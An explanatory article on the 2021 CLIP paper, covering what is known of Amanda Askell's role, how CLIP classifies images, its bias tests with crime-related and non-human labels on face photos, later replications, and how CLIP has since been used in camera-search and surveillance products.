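# Amanda Askell and the CLIP Paper's Analysis of Bias and Surveillance Risks

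## The CLIP paper and what is known of Askell's part in it

Amanda Askell is a Scottish philosopher who works on artificial intelligence. She completed a PhD at New York University in 2018 with a thesis on infinite ethics, the study of how to rank worlds that contain infinitely many people. That November she joined the AI company OpenAI as a research scientist on its policy team. In March 2021 she moved to Anthropic, where she became known for shaping the character of its model Claude. Shortly before the move, OpenAI released a paper on CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), a model that scores how well a piece of text matches an image. The paper lists Askell as one of twelve authors.

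*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Alec Radford, Jong Wook Kim and ten colleagues, mostly measures how well CLIP recognises things. Section 7, "Broader Impacts", covers what could go wrong when people use the model. It includes tests for bias on photos of faces and tests of CLIP's usefulness in surveillance. Both sets of tests depend on the fact that CLIP's user writes the list of possible answers.

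### How CLIP works

Most earlier image classifiers learned a fixed list of categories from photos that people had labelled by hand. Hand labelling is expensive. ImageNet, the best-known collection of this kind, required more than 25,000 workers to annotate 14 million images, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's blog post announcing the model. The fixed list is also limiting, since a classifier trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000 categories can predict only those.

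The researchers trained CLIP on 400 million images paired with text that already accompanied them on the internet. They found the pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, and took at most 20,000 pairs per query to keep the mix broad. They did not filter the pairs for quality or content, so the training data included whatever people habitually write next to pictures of other people.

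The model consists of an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers, in the best version), and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. Each training step took a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs and computed the similarity of every image to every text. Only 32,768 of the roughly one billion combinations are true pairs, and the model has to pick out the right text for each image and the right image for each text. Training adjusts both encoders so that true pairs end up with similar vectors and false pairs with dissimilar ones.

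CLIP learns to match images with captions rather than to write captions. The researchers started with a model that predicted the text of captions, but OpenAI reports that matching was four to ten times more efficient at reaching a given accuracy on ImageNet. The best version trained for about two weeks on 256 graphics processors.

To use the finished model as a classifier, someone writes down the candidate labels as text, say "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". The text encoder turns each label into a vector, and the probability of label $k$ is

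$$P(k \mid \text{image}) = \frac{\exp\big(s \cdot \cos(x, v_k)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s \cdot \cos(x, v_j)\big)}$$

where $x$ is the image's vector, $v_k$ is the vector of label $k$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the labels on the list. The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The scale $s$ is a single positive number that the model learns in training, with a ceiling of 100. It is there because the cosines tend to lie close together, and multiplying them by a large number before taking the exponential turns small differences into decisive ones.

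Suppose, for example, that a photo has a cosine of 0.25 with the dog label and 0.20 with the cat label. With $s$ at 100, the dog label gets 99.3% of the probability. If we add a third label, "a photo of a fox", with a cosine of 0.26, the fox label gets 73% and the dog label drops to 27%. The dog label is still about 148 times as probable as the cat label, but adding the fox label has changed the model's answer from dog to fox.

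CLIP's probabilities always add up to one across the labels the user supplies, so it can't reject the whole list. This matters a good deal when the photos are of people, because if every label is an insult, CLIP will still rate one of them the most likely. The CLIP paper calls decisions about which labels to offer and how to word them "class design", and a good part of its bias testing consists of changing the labels while leaving the model unchanged.

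The wording of the labels also affects accuracy. "Boxer" could mean an athlete or a breed of dog, and the label alone gives the text encoder no context to distinguish them. Radford and colleagues found that writing "A photo of a" before each category name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points over the bare names. For a collection of pet photos, they added "a type of pet" at the end.

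Sorting images this way, with no training examples for the categories, is called zero-shot classification. The authors often compare it with a linear probe, in which they leave the image encoder unchanged and train a simple classifier on its output using labelled examples. A probe shows what information the encoder has learned to extract, even when zero-shot classification fails to use it. On ImageNet, a probe beat zero-shot CLIP by almost 10 percentage points. But it did no better on average across seven other datasets that test whether accuracy holds up on different kinds of images, and OpenAI took this as a sign that part of the gain came from fitting the classifier to ImageNet in particular.

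Zero-shot CLIP reached a top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the first choice is correct) of 76.2% on ImageNet. This matched ResNet-50, a standard earlier classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled examples on which ResNet-50 had trained. But CLIP scored 88% on handwritten digits, where people score 99.75%, and did only slightly better than guessing at counting the objects in a picture. The authors were therefore assessing the risks of a model with broad but uneven abilities, which anyone could apply to a new task by typing a list of words.

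### Authors and dates

OpenAI announced CLIP on 5 January 2021 in a blog post that referred readers to the full paper on the company's site. Radford and colleagues submitted the paper to the public research archive arXiv on 26 February. Askell joined Anthropic the following month, so her work on the February version dates from her time at OpenAI. In July, Radford and colleagues published a conference version in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. This version is 16 pages long, far shorter than the February manuscript, and its abstract mentions neither bias nor surveillance. The full broader-impacts section is in the February version.

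The paper lists twelve authors in this order: Radford, Kim, Chris Hallacy, Aditya Ramesh, Gabriel Goh, Sandhini Agarwal, Girish Sastry, Askell, Pamela Mishkin, Jack Clark, Gretchen Krueger and Ilya Sutskever. It gives OpenAI as their affiliation and does not sort them by team. Clark had been the company's policy director, and Agarwal, Sastry, Askell, Mishkin and Krueger all worked on policy there. These six are listed together, from sixth to eleventh, between the people who built the model and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. The order of names can't establish that the six joined the paper for Section 7, though that is a natural guess, and it certainly can't show how they split the work.

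### The evidence on who did what

Unlike many papers with long author lists, the CLIP paper has no statement of contributions in its body or appendices, apart from a note that Radford and Kim contributed equally. The acknowledgments thank Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield for feedback on the broader-impacts section, but the paper does not identify who drafted it. Solaiman and Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI, and Hadfield, a law professor, advised the company.

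*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues on OpenAI's language model GPT-3, ends with a detailed list of contributions. Five of the six policy people on the CLIP paper, all but Mishkin, were also authors on this one. According to the list, Askell helped write the paper, and she and Sastry conducted the human evaluations of the model. In the main evaluation, people tried to distinguish news articles written by GPT-3 from articles by human journalists, and for the largest model they were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Agarwal conducted the analysis of fairness and representation, the part of the GPT-3 paper closest to CLIP's bias tests. Krueger edited the policy sections and looked for weaknesses in them, and Clark led the work on ethical impacts as a whole.

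If the team divided the work for CLIP as it had for GPT-3, Agarwal would have been the most likely person to run the bias tests, and Askell and Sastry the most likely to run anything involving human subjects. That assumption is quite uncertain, because people change tasks between projects and the broader-impacts section of the CLIP paper covers surveillance, which has no direct counterpart in the GPT-3 list.

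The byline of a later paper suggests the same thing. In August 2021, Agarwal, Krueger, Clark, Radford, Kim and Brundage published *Evaluating CLIP*, a follow-up on the risk analysis, and Askell is not among its authors. Her departure from OpenAI might be enough to explain this, but Clark had also left for Anthropic and is still listed.

On her personal site, in *About Me*, Askell describes her time on OpenAI's policy team as work on "AI safety via debate and human baselines for AI performance". Safety via debate is a proposal to have two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the judge can then supervise systems that know more than the judge does. A human baseline measures how well people do at a task, for comparison with a machine. A biography from her OpenAI years, Harvard's *Amanda Askell*, gives her field as ethics and policy and lists responsible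 AI development, cooperation and safety via debate as her topics. Neither page mentions CLIP, bias testing or surveillance, but short biographies leave out most of what a person has done, so the omission is weak evidence about her role in the paper. Human baselines are one of the two topics she chose to mention from more than two years at the company, and the CLIP paper includes a human baseline experiment.

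### The comparison with people

The experiment is in Section 4 of the paper, separate from the broader-impacts section. Radford and colleagues wanted to know how well people would do at a task on which zero-shot CLIP did well, and how much a few examples would help them. They had five people look at each of the 3,669 test photos in the Oxford-IIIT Pets dataset and choose which of 37 cat and dog breeds it showed. Anyone who was completely uncertain could answer "I don't know". In the zero-shot condition, participants saw no examples and could not search the internet. In the other conditions, they first saw one or two sample photos of each breed.

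| | Accuracy on all photos | Majority vote on all photos | Accuracy when a person ventured a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no examples | 53.7% | 57.0% | 69.7% |
| People, one example per breed | 75.7% | 80.3% | 78.5% |
| People, two examples per breed | 75.7% | 85.0% | 79.2% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 93.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The authors checked whether the participants were trying, and found that they scored 94% on an easier set of everyday objects and between 97% and 100% on photos included as tests of attention.

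The 40-point gap between CLIP and people given no examples overstates the difference in their visual ability. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images, and many of those captions presumably named a breed. "Zero-shot" here means that CLIP had no labelled examples from this dataset. Many of the participants may never have learned what a Birman cat looks like, and they couldn't work that out from the photo.

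The CLIP paper focuses more on the rise in people's average accuracy from 53.7% to 75.7% when they were shown one photo of each breed. A second photo added nothing to the average, and almost all of the gain came on photos about which people had been uncertain. The participants knew which breeds they didn't know and used the examples to learn them. CLIP had no comparable way of combining an example with what it had already learned. The usual method was to train a linear probe on the examples, which discards the text labels and starts the classifier from scratch. Across the paper's datasets, such a probe needed about four examples per category on average to match CLIP given no examples. The paper concludes that large improvements are still possible in how models learn from a few examples. It also reports that the breeds CLIP got wrong most often tended to be the ones people found hard, and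 suggests mislabelled photos and unusual pictures as likely reasons.

Askell may have run this experiment, since it matches her description of her work and resembles what the GPT-3 list credits to her, but no source confirms this. Sastry shared the GPT-3 credit and also co-wrote the CLIP paper, so the same reasoning applies equally to Sastry. The phrase "human baselines" on Askell's site could also refer to the GPT-3 evaluations or to work that OpenAI never published.

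There is less evidence of Askell's part in the risk analysis. She is an author on the paper, she worked on the team whose members make up half its author list, and she trained in ethics. She may have designed some of the tests, written some of the text or only commented on it. Her contribution to the broader-impacts section is unspecified, so credit for its tests and arguments goes to the authors as a group.

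## Testing face photos against crime-related and non-human labels

One bias test in the CLIP paper used photos of faces and a list of labels that included insults. It was meant to detect denigration harm, which occurs when a system describes people in demeaning terms. In a well-known earlier case, Google's photo app tagged pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, both of them Black, as "gorillas" in 2015. The problem was still unsolved in 2023, according to *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023).

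The photos came from FairFace, a collection that Kärkkäinen and Joo built from Flickr images because white faces dominated the existing datasets. *FairFace* (2019) describes 108,501 photos labeled by age, gender and seven race groups. The CLIP researchers had the model choose one of 21 labels for each of 10,000 of these photos. Fourteen of the labels combined one of the seven race groups with a gender. The researchers added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three crime-related ones ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

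*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) identifies the version of the model as ViT-L/14. Its figures match those in the February paper to the decimal, so the two papers evidently describe the same run and do not independently confirm each other.

CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the photos, with a confidence interval of 4.6% to 5.4%. It gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the photos of men and 9.8% of the photos of women. The table below shows the rates by race, and its last column is the sum of the other two.

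| FairFace race group | Crime-related label | Non-human label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

CLIP applied non-human labels most often to Black faces, at almost twice the rate for Indian faces, which came next. But it applied crime-related labels most often to White and Indian faces, followed by Middle Eastern and then Black faces.

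However, the crime-related rate for Black faces may be too low. Each photo gets only one label, so a face that CLIP labeled "gorilla" couldn't also count as crime-related. Without the four non-human labels, CLIP would presumably have given some of those faces a crime-related label instead. When both kinds of label are counted together, Black, White and Indian faces were mislabeled at about the same rate.

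The high rate for White faces is harder to explain, and the CLIP paper offers no explanation. CLIP may choose a harmful label most readily when the correct label is a poor match. In a separate test on FairFace, zero-shot CLIP got the race right for only 58.3% of White faces, against 91.3% of all the others, and Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, also found CLIP less accurate on White faces. People who caption a photo of a white man seldom mention that he is white, so a label containing the word "White" might score low on such a photo, making it easier for "criminal" to score higher. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain the rate for Indian faces.

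The crime-related rates by race and by gender also seem slightly inconsistent. The rates by race average about 14.6%. For the rates of 16.5% for men and 9.8% for women to produce the same average, about seven in ten of the photos would have to show men, although FairFace is meant to be roughly balanced by gender. The discrepancy is too small to affect the rankings, but it is a reason not to rely on the decimals.

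### Adding the label "child"

The CLIP paper also breaks the results down by age. People under 20 had the highest rates, with about 14% getting a non-human label and 18% a crime-related one. The crime-related rate for people between 20 and 60 was about 12%. But the list of labels had no word for a young person, so CLIP could only label a photo of a baby as a man, a woman, an animal or some kind of criminal.

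So the authors ran the test again with "child" as a 22nd label. Here is the share of photos in each age group that received any of the seven harmful labels.

| Age | Original labels | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
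| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

OpenAI reported that the rate for people aged 0 to 20 fell from about 32.3% to about 8.7%. Most of the drop came from children under ten. The rate for teenagers only halved, which makes sense because "child" doesn't describe a 17-year-old well, and the rates for adults barely changed.

Adding a harmless label can reduce the number of photos given harmful labels but can't increase it. The experiment measured the size of this reduction. Nearly all the photos of small children that had received a harmful label lost it when the new label was added.

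An invented example shows what happens to a single photo. Suppose that the only labels for a picture of a boy are "man" and "thief", and that we then add "child". With $s$ at 100 again, the probabilities are:

| | Similarity | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| "man" | 0.235 | 38% | 10% |
| "thief" | 0.240 | 62% | 16% |
| "child" | 0.255 | – | 74% |

The model's answer changes from "thief" to "child", so the photo no longer counts toward the harmful labels. But "thief" is still about 1.65 times as probable as "man", just as the dog label stayed more probable than the cat label when we added the fox.

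Adding the label "child" changes CLIP's label for this boy's photo from "thief" to "child", but it doesn't remove the association between his face and the word "thief". If another user later leaves "child" off the list, CLIP will label the photo "thief" again.

Sun and colleagues propose a more general correction that works in a similar way. They tested CLIP and three other models on four sets of photos, adding one of 15 extra labels at a time, some negative ("criminal"), some positive ("hero") and some neutral ("person"). They used a small set of labelled photos to learn an adjustment to each label's score, and report less bias in 99.17% of 240 combinations of model, photos and extra label. Because the method doesn't retrain the model, it takes little compute but leaves the model's underlying associations unchanged.

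### Later tests with other labels and photos

Birhane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023, keeping the seven harmful labels unchanged but replacing the fourteen ordinary ones with a single label, "human being". They used the neutral-expression photos from the Chicago Face Database, which has portraits of 597 people who consented, were paid and stated their own race and gender. Everyone in the photos wears the same grey T-shirt against a white background.

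OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose a harmful label for nearly 87% of the photos, most often "suspicious person". Birhane and colleagues call their measure a probability, but they calculate it as the share of photos for which "human being" scored highest, about 80 of the 597.

In the 2021 test, each adult's photo had an accurate label available. Here the only suitable label was "human being", which hardly anyone uses to caption a portrait. The photos may also have contributed to the higher rate, since an unsmiling face against a blank wall looks a little like a police booking photo. The results therefore don't show that CLIP is four or five times as biased as the 2021 test suggested. The 87% does show how badly the model can do with a poorly written list, even when the only change is replacing fourteen labels with one.

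In *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024), Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues at Meta tested several models on face crops from videos of more than 5,500 people in seven countries. The labels were the 1,000 standard ImageNet categories plus "people" and "face". The team classed 20 of these as harmful, namely 18 kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". They counted a result as harmful if such labels made up most of the model's top five.

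For CLIP, the researchers report harmful results for 72.9% of people with the darkest skin and 21.6% of those with the lightest. BLIP-2, a newer model that does better on standard vision tests, had lower rates, 44.5% and 6.7%, but a larger ratio between them. The researchers also found 245 people whose results were harmful in every one of their videos, so bad lighting or an odd camera angle probably doesn't explain those results.

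The rates depend heavily on the scoring rule. With 18 primates and only two general words for a person on the list, a result could count as harmful even if CLIP ranked "face" first and "people" second, followed by three monkeys. The comparison between groups is more reliable because the same labels and rule applied to every group, and it agrees with the high non-human rate for Black faces in 2021.

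The results for gender and age are less clear. ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP versions, gave harmful results for 57.5% of cisgender women and 27.5% of cisgender men, whereas in 2021 men had received more of the harmful labels. But the 2021 gender figures cover only crime-related labels and these cover only non-human labels, so both results could be true of the same model. BLIP-2 gave harmful results for more men (45.7%) than women (33.6%). CLIP's harmful results were more common among middle-aged and older people than among the young, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. However, the youngest group in this study includes people up to age 24, so the results provide little evidence about small children, who were the worst affected in 2021.

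All of these tests make labels compete, which means that every rate depends on what else is on the list. Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, avoided the problem by taking one phrase at a time. For each of 374 words they measured how closely the text matched every FairFace photo in their set, and scored its association with a group $G$ as

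$$\frac{\text{mean similarity to photos of } G \;-\; \text{mean similarity to all other photos}}{\text{standard deviation of similarity over all photos}}$$

A score of 1 means that the group's photos are, on average, one standard deviation closer to the word than everyone else's. Adding or removing other words doesn't change the score.

They applied this to OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP that outside researchers trained on public data. The crime and justice word most associated with Middle Eastern faces was "terrorist" (1.05). For Black faces it was "felon" (0.37), for White faces "psychopath" (0.32) and for Latino faces "gang-related" (0.2). OpenAI's own model also linked Middle Eastern men with "terrorist". The 2021 list did not include that word. If it had been used in place of "thief", the crime-related column might well have ranked the groups differently, and Middle Eastern faces seem the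 most likely to have moved up.

Hamidieh and colleagues also examined a version of CLIP that other researchers had adjusted to reduce gender bias. It showed less gender bias but the most racial bias of the four models in the study, and its association of Middle Eastern men with "terrorist" had grown stronger.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to other photos or to products built on CLIP. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, measured bias in 29 CLIP models, first on a whole set of photos and then on clusters of similar ones. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest on pictures with guitars. They then built the models into systems that answer questions about images or write captions, and tested whether each model's bias correlated with the bias of the resulting system. No measure of bias, task or personal attribute gave a consistently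 strong correlation. They suggest that fitting different CLIP models to the same language model makes their internal representations more alike, which would remove some of the differences in bias. This test covered only those two uses, so it doesn't rule out bias when someone types a list of labels into CLIP directly.

### Training data as a possible cause

These results probably stem from the text that accompanies pictures of people in the training data. OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, so researchers have mostly studied a public substitute, the LAION datasets, which come from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

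Birhane and colleagues ran their test on three models with the same design and size but different training data. The table shows the share of all photos whose top label was "human being", and the share of photos of Black men and women whose top label was "criminal".

| Training data | "Human being", everyone | "Criminal", Black men | "Criminal", Black women |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 13.4% | 20.4% | 22.1% |
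| LAION-400M (400 million pairs) | 18.6% | 14.0% | 21.2% |
| LAION-2B-en (2.3 billion pairs) | 9.4% | 77.4% | 41.3% |

Moving from the smaller LAION dataset to the larger one raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 percentage points and raised the "criminal" rate for Black men from 14% to 77%. The design, photos and labels stayed the same, so the difference must come from training, but it is less clear what in the training caused it. The researchers ran an automatic detector over samples of the captions and found that the share of hateful, targeted or aggressive ones rose from 0.298% to 0.344%. That increase is statistically significant, but it seems far too small to explain the jump in the "criminal" rate by itself. Some of the gap could also be due to chance differences between training runs, since there is only one model per dataset.

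Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, examined the smaller dataset directly. They used automatic classifiers to label the apparent gender and race of almost 200 million people in its images. They then compared the people in images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words with the people in the dataset as a whole. Men appeared 57% more often than expected. Middle Eastern people appeared 206% more often, Black people 51% more often, and South Asian people 13% more often. White and East Asian people each appeared 22% less often than expected.

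Girrbach and colleagues present these figures as confirming the 2021 results. The two studies do agree for men and for East Asian faces, which have low rates in both. They disagree for White faces, which had the highest crime-related rate in CLIP's test but are underrepresented among LAION's crime captions. The rate for Indian faces doesn't fit well either. If OpenAI's data resembled LAION's, CLIP's labels for these groups can't just reflect how often crime words appeared beside their pictures.

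The evidence is better for gender. The same researchers studied about 2,300 words for social roles and occupations. For each word, they compared the share of women in images captioned with it to how much more closely a CLIP model matched it to women than to men. A straight line through the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's matches, depending on the photos used to test it. Simple counts of the people pictured therefore largely predict which words CLIP associates more with men or with women. The researchers' results for race were inconclusive because too few of the relevant captions came with pictures of people who weren't white.

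A shortage of pictures can't fully explain the harmful labels either. In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) sampled about 80,000 faces from the larger LAION collection and estimated that 50% to 60% were White, with Black, Indian and Latino people all underrepresented. If scarcity alone led to harmful labels, White faces should have had low rates of them in the 2021 test, and East Asian faces should not have had the lowest.

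LAION is also an imperfect substitute for OpenAI's data, partly because CLIP was used to build it. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) describes how researchers use OpenAI's model to filter image-caption pairs from Common Crawl. A pair needed a CLIP similarity of at least 0.3 to enter LAION-400M and at least 0.28 to enter the larger dataset. If CLIP already associates a certain kind of face with the word "criminal", a pair that makes the same link is slightly more likely to pass the filter. Some of the resemblance between LAION's captions and CLIP's behaviour could therefore come from CLIP itself.

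Without OpenAI's image-text pairs, nobody outside the company can count how often crime words accompanied pictures of White or Indian men, or check what words people used for pictures of toddlers. They also can't retrain the model without the offending captions to see whether the labels change. Anyone can test part of the guess about White faces by rewording the fourteen ordinary labels, running the public model again and seeing whether the 24.9% falls. Testing whether the captions in OpenAI's data left out the word "white" would require the captions.

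## Testing CLIP on surveillance tasks

After the bias tests, the authors measured how useful CLIP would be for surveillance. They wanted to try the model on a use with large consequences for society and help researchers develop norms and checks for general-purpose vision models. They wrote that choosing surveillance did not signal enthusiasm for it.

Later research supports the choice to test CLIP on surveillance tasks. In 2025 *Nature* published a study by Kalluri, Agnew, Cheng and colleagues of more than 19,000 papers on computer vision and 23,000 patents. Trinity College Dublin, where one of the researchers works, reports that the number of papers linked to surveillance patents grew five-fold, though some of that growth may reflect a larger field. According to Nature Asia, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents in a random sample involved extracting data about people. The study covers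 computer vision as a whole, so it isn't evidence about CLIP itself.

### The camera test

The CLIP paper tested whether the model could recognise the main subject of a surveillance image, such as an empty parking lot or a school campus. The test used 515 images from 12 video sequences, all low-resolution footage of real outdoor scenes without actors. For each image, CLIP had to pick the correct hand-written caption from at least six options. Its top-1 accuracy was 91.8%, while random guessing would have scored at most 17%.

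A harder version of the test added a caption that was nearly right. For a parking lot with a white car, for example, the list might include "parking lot with red car". Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time.

Those last two figures add up to 91.8%, the original accuracy. As with the label "child", adding a caption can only move images from the existing captions to the new one. So if the rest of each list stayed the same, CLIP chose the near-miss captions only for images it had previously got right. It still chose the correct caption for about 56% of all the images it had originally got right, which is not much better than a coin toss.

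In a separate test of small details, CLIP chose between two captions, one of which mentioned something like a person standing in the corner. Its results were close to chance.

The test was fairly small. Frames from the same video tend to look alike, so 515 images from 12 sequences provide much less evidence than 515 unrelated scenes would. The scores also depend on how similar the authors made the captions.

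### The celebrity test

The other test used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. The authors gave CLIP about 8,000 photos and a list of names, and counted how often it ranked the right name first.

| Version of CLIP | 100 names | 1,000 names | 2,000 names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| RN50x64 | 56.4% | 39.5% | 38.4% |
| RN50x16 | 52.7% | 37.4% | 36.3% |
| RN50x4 | 52.8% | 38.1% | 37.3% |
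| Guessing | 1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

Commercial systems such as Google's Celebrity Recognition did better. The CLIP paper still considered the result notable because nobody had trained CLIP to recognise celebrities. It had learned the names from captions on the internet, and a user could turn it into a crude face-recognition system by typing a list of names. The paper concluded that anyone deploying such a model should first study how it behaves in that setting. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the figures in August 2021 but left out the camera test.

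These accuracies don't show how well CLIP would work on a street camera, where most passers-by aren't on any list of wanted people. It would give a stranger some celebrity's name unless the user added a cutoff or another label. CelebA also contains mostly lighter-skinned faces, and the authors couldn't control for race, gender or age, so the test doesn't show which groups CLIP would misidentify most often.

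The CLIP paper predicted that models would need fewer and fewer photos of a person to link a face to a name. It also predicted that CLIP would have little appeal for tasks that specialised systems already did well, such as face recognition, but would make niche kinds of surveillance possible and reduce the skill needed to build them.

### How many photos a model needs to learn a face

The authors based the forecast about photos on the table above, in which the best version of CLIP named more people than the smaller ones. This is fairly weak support because RN50x16 did slightly worse than the smaller RN50x4, and the table doesn't show how many photos of each celebrity were in the training data.

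In *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) tested the link between photos and names more directly. They gave a model up to 30 photos of a person and had it choose a name for each one from a list of 1,000, using 21 phrasings. If the person's real name was the most common answer for at least one phrasing, they concluded that the training data included captioned photos of that person.

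They ran the test on models trained on public data. For the three models trained on LAION-400M, they used 144 celebrities who appeared fewer than 300 times in the data and eight who didn't appear at all. Each model detected, on average, more than 69% of the people in the data and wrongly flagged none of the eight. The largest model detected about three in five of the people with only 25 to 50 photos among the 400 million.

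Eight people are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. But Hintersdorf and colleagues also trained models on a much smaller dataset of 2.8 million pairs, adding photos of 100 celebrities and leaving out 100 others. In these models, the false-alarm rate stayed below 1.8%. They detected about two in three of the added celebrities when the dataset included ten photos of each, and about one in four when it included only one.

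Ten photos in 2.8 million is at least 28 times the proportion of 50 in 400 million, so the smaller dataset doesn't show that less capable models need fewer photos. These detection rates also aren't comparable with CLIP's 59.2% on CelebA, because the researchers had up to 30 photos and 21 attempts per person, while the CelebA test scored photos one at a time.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Among the LAION models, the largest had a detection rate 11.75 percentage points higher than the smallest, which fits the forecast. On the smaller dataset, size made no noticeable difference, but with 75 photos per person those models already detected over 95% of people, so there was little room for improvement. *Captured by Captions* (2025) compares two CLIP models trained on the same data with the same settings and finds that the larger one memorised more. It also finds that training with more captions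 reduces memorisation, so better training methods could offset some of the effect of size.

Newer commercial models provide less evidence than one might expect. The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition* reported that GPT-4 could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, but not people with few photos online. OpenAI then restricted the ability. In its 2023 system card (a safety report) for the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, OpenAI describes testing the model on CelebA and other photos, including pictures of employees. OpenAI reports getting the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify people, but the refusal rate doesn't show whether the model could have identified them.

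So the forecast has some support, mainly from the LAION models. The studies do show that a CLIP-type model can learn the face and name of someone who appears only a few dozen times in hundreds of millions of pictures.

### CLIP against specialised face recognition

The forecast that CLIP would have little appeal where specialised systems existed has held up well for face recognition. *Foundation versus Domain-specific Models* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) compared general models with AdaFace and ArcFace, two systems built only to recognise faces. Each model judged whether two photos showed the same person. The table gives the share of same-person pairs each model accepted when set to wrongly accept only one in 10,000 pairs of different people.

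| Model | LFW, close crop | LFW, with background | WebFace42M sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaFace | 99.09% | 77.31% | 99.29% |
| CLIP | 63.49% | 70.68% | 30.86% |
| OpenCLIP | 64.97% | 81.73% | 32.58% |
| BLIP-2 | 78.85% | 41.92% | 50.21% |

LFW is an older set of about 13,000 photos, and the WebFace42M sample contains photos of 50,000 people. CLIP did better on LFW when the photos included hair, shoulders and background, and OpenCLIP beat AdaFace on those photos. This gives OpenCLIP little practical advantage, because a face-recognition system can crop the photo first.

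Much higher scores for general models depend on a looser limit on false matches. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (Sony, Farmanifard and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96.77% of same-person pairs in LFW were correctly matched without extra training, but one in 100 different-person pairs was wrongly accepted. If a camera compared 10,000 passers-by with one wanted person, that setting would produce about 100 false matches, compared with one at the stricter setting.

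A general model can sometimes help a specialised one. On IJB-B, a harder set of photos, adding CLIP's score to AdaFace's raised the rate from 72.64% to 80.06% with one false match in a million allowed. But ArcFace reached 81.27% on its own, and adding CLIP cut AdaFace's rate from 87.37% to 66.07% on another set, IJB-S.

More recently, *Balancing Foundation Models and Trait-Specific Learning for Forehead-Crease Recognition* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini with models trained to identify people by their forehead creases, and the specialised models still performed better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, however, so the comparison doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform.

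### Plain-language search in camera systems

The forecast about niche surveillance came true on a larger scale than "niche" suggests. Several companies now let users search camera footage by typing a description, and at least some of these products run on CLIP.

Verkada's *Scaling Natural-Language Video Search* describes a tool that the security-camera company launched in May 2024. The tool uses an open-source version of CLIP. Verkada's cameras detect people and vehicles and cut out a picture of each. The system stores CLIP's vector for each picture, and when someone types "person wearing a green hat", it returns the best matches.

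Verkada says the system supports more than 31,000 organisations and handles over 800 million vectors and thousands of searches a day. The system computes these vectors in advance, so it processes pictures of people whether or not anyone searches for them.

The cropping also avoids a weakness that the 2021 tests exposed. CLIP did badly at detecting a person in the corner of a scene, and the CLIP paper notes that the model wasn't designed to find objects within an image. In Verkada's system, a separate detector finds the person, and CLIP only has to match the cropped picture to a description.

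Network Optix's *Reconfigurable, Prompt-Based Video Detection at the Edge with OpenAI's CLIP and Nx* (2025) goes further, describing a system that sets off an alarm when video matches a typed description. Users could set one camera to detect a car crash and another to detect a person lying down, with no retraining or coding. The company was demonstrating the system in May 2025 and planned to let developers test it later that year, although OpenAI's model card for CLIP had ruled out surveillance uses. Intel's *Rockets to Retail* also describes Network Optix's use of CLIP, and says a receptionist could operate the system and that it does not perform facial recognition.

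Frigate, camera software that people can run on their own computers, uses Jina AI's CLIP models for search but doesn't allow this kind of alarm. Frigate's *Semantic Search* explains that CLIP can confuse similar images and that its scores are often too close together to set a reliable cutoff. The near-miss captions revealed much the same problem in 2021. The problem matters less in a search, where a person can ignore wrong results, than in an automatic alarm.

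"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" correctly predicted that CLIP would reduce the skill needed to build surveillance systems, at least small ones. Frigate's search runs on an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, and its users don't have to train a model. Verkada needed engineers to build a database that could handle its volume of footage, so large systems still require considerable expertise.

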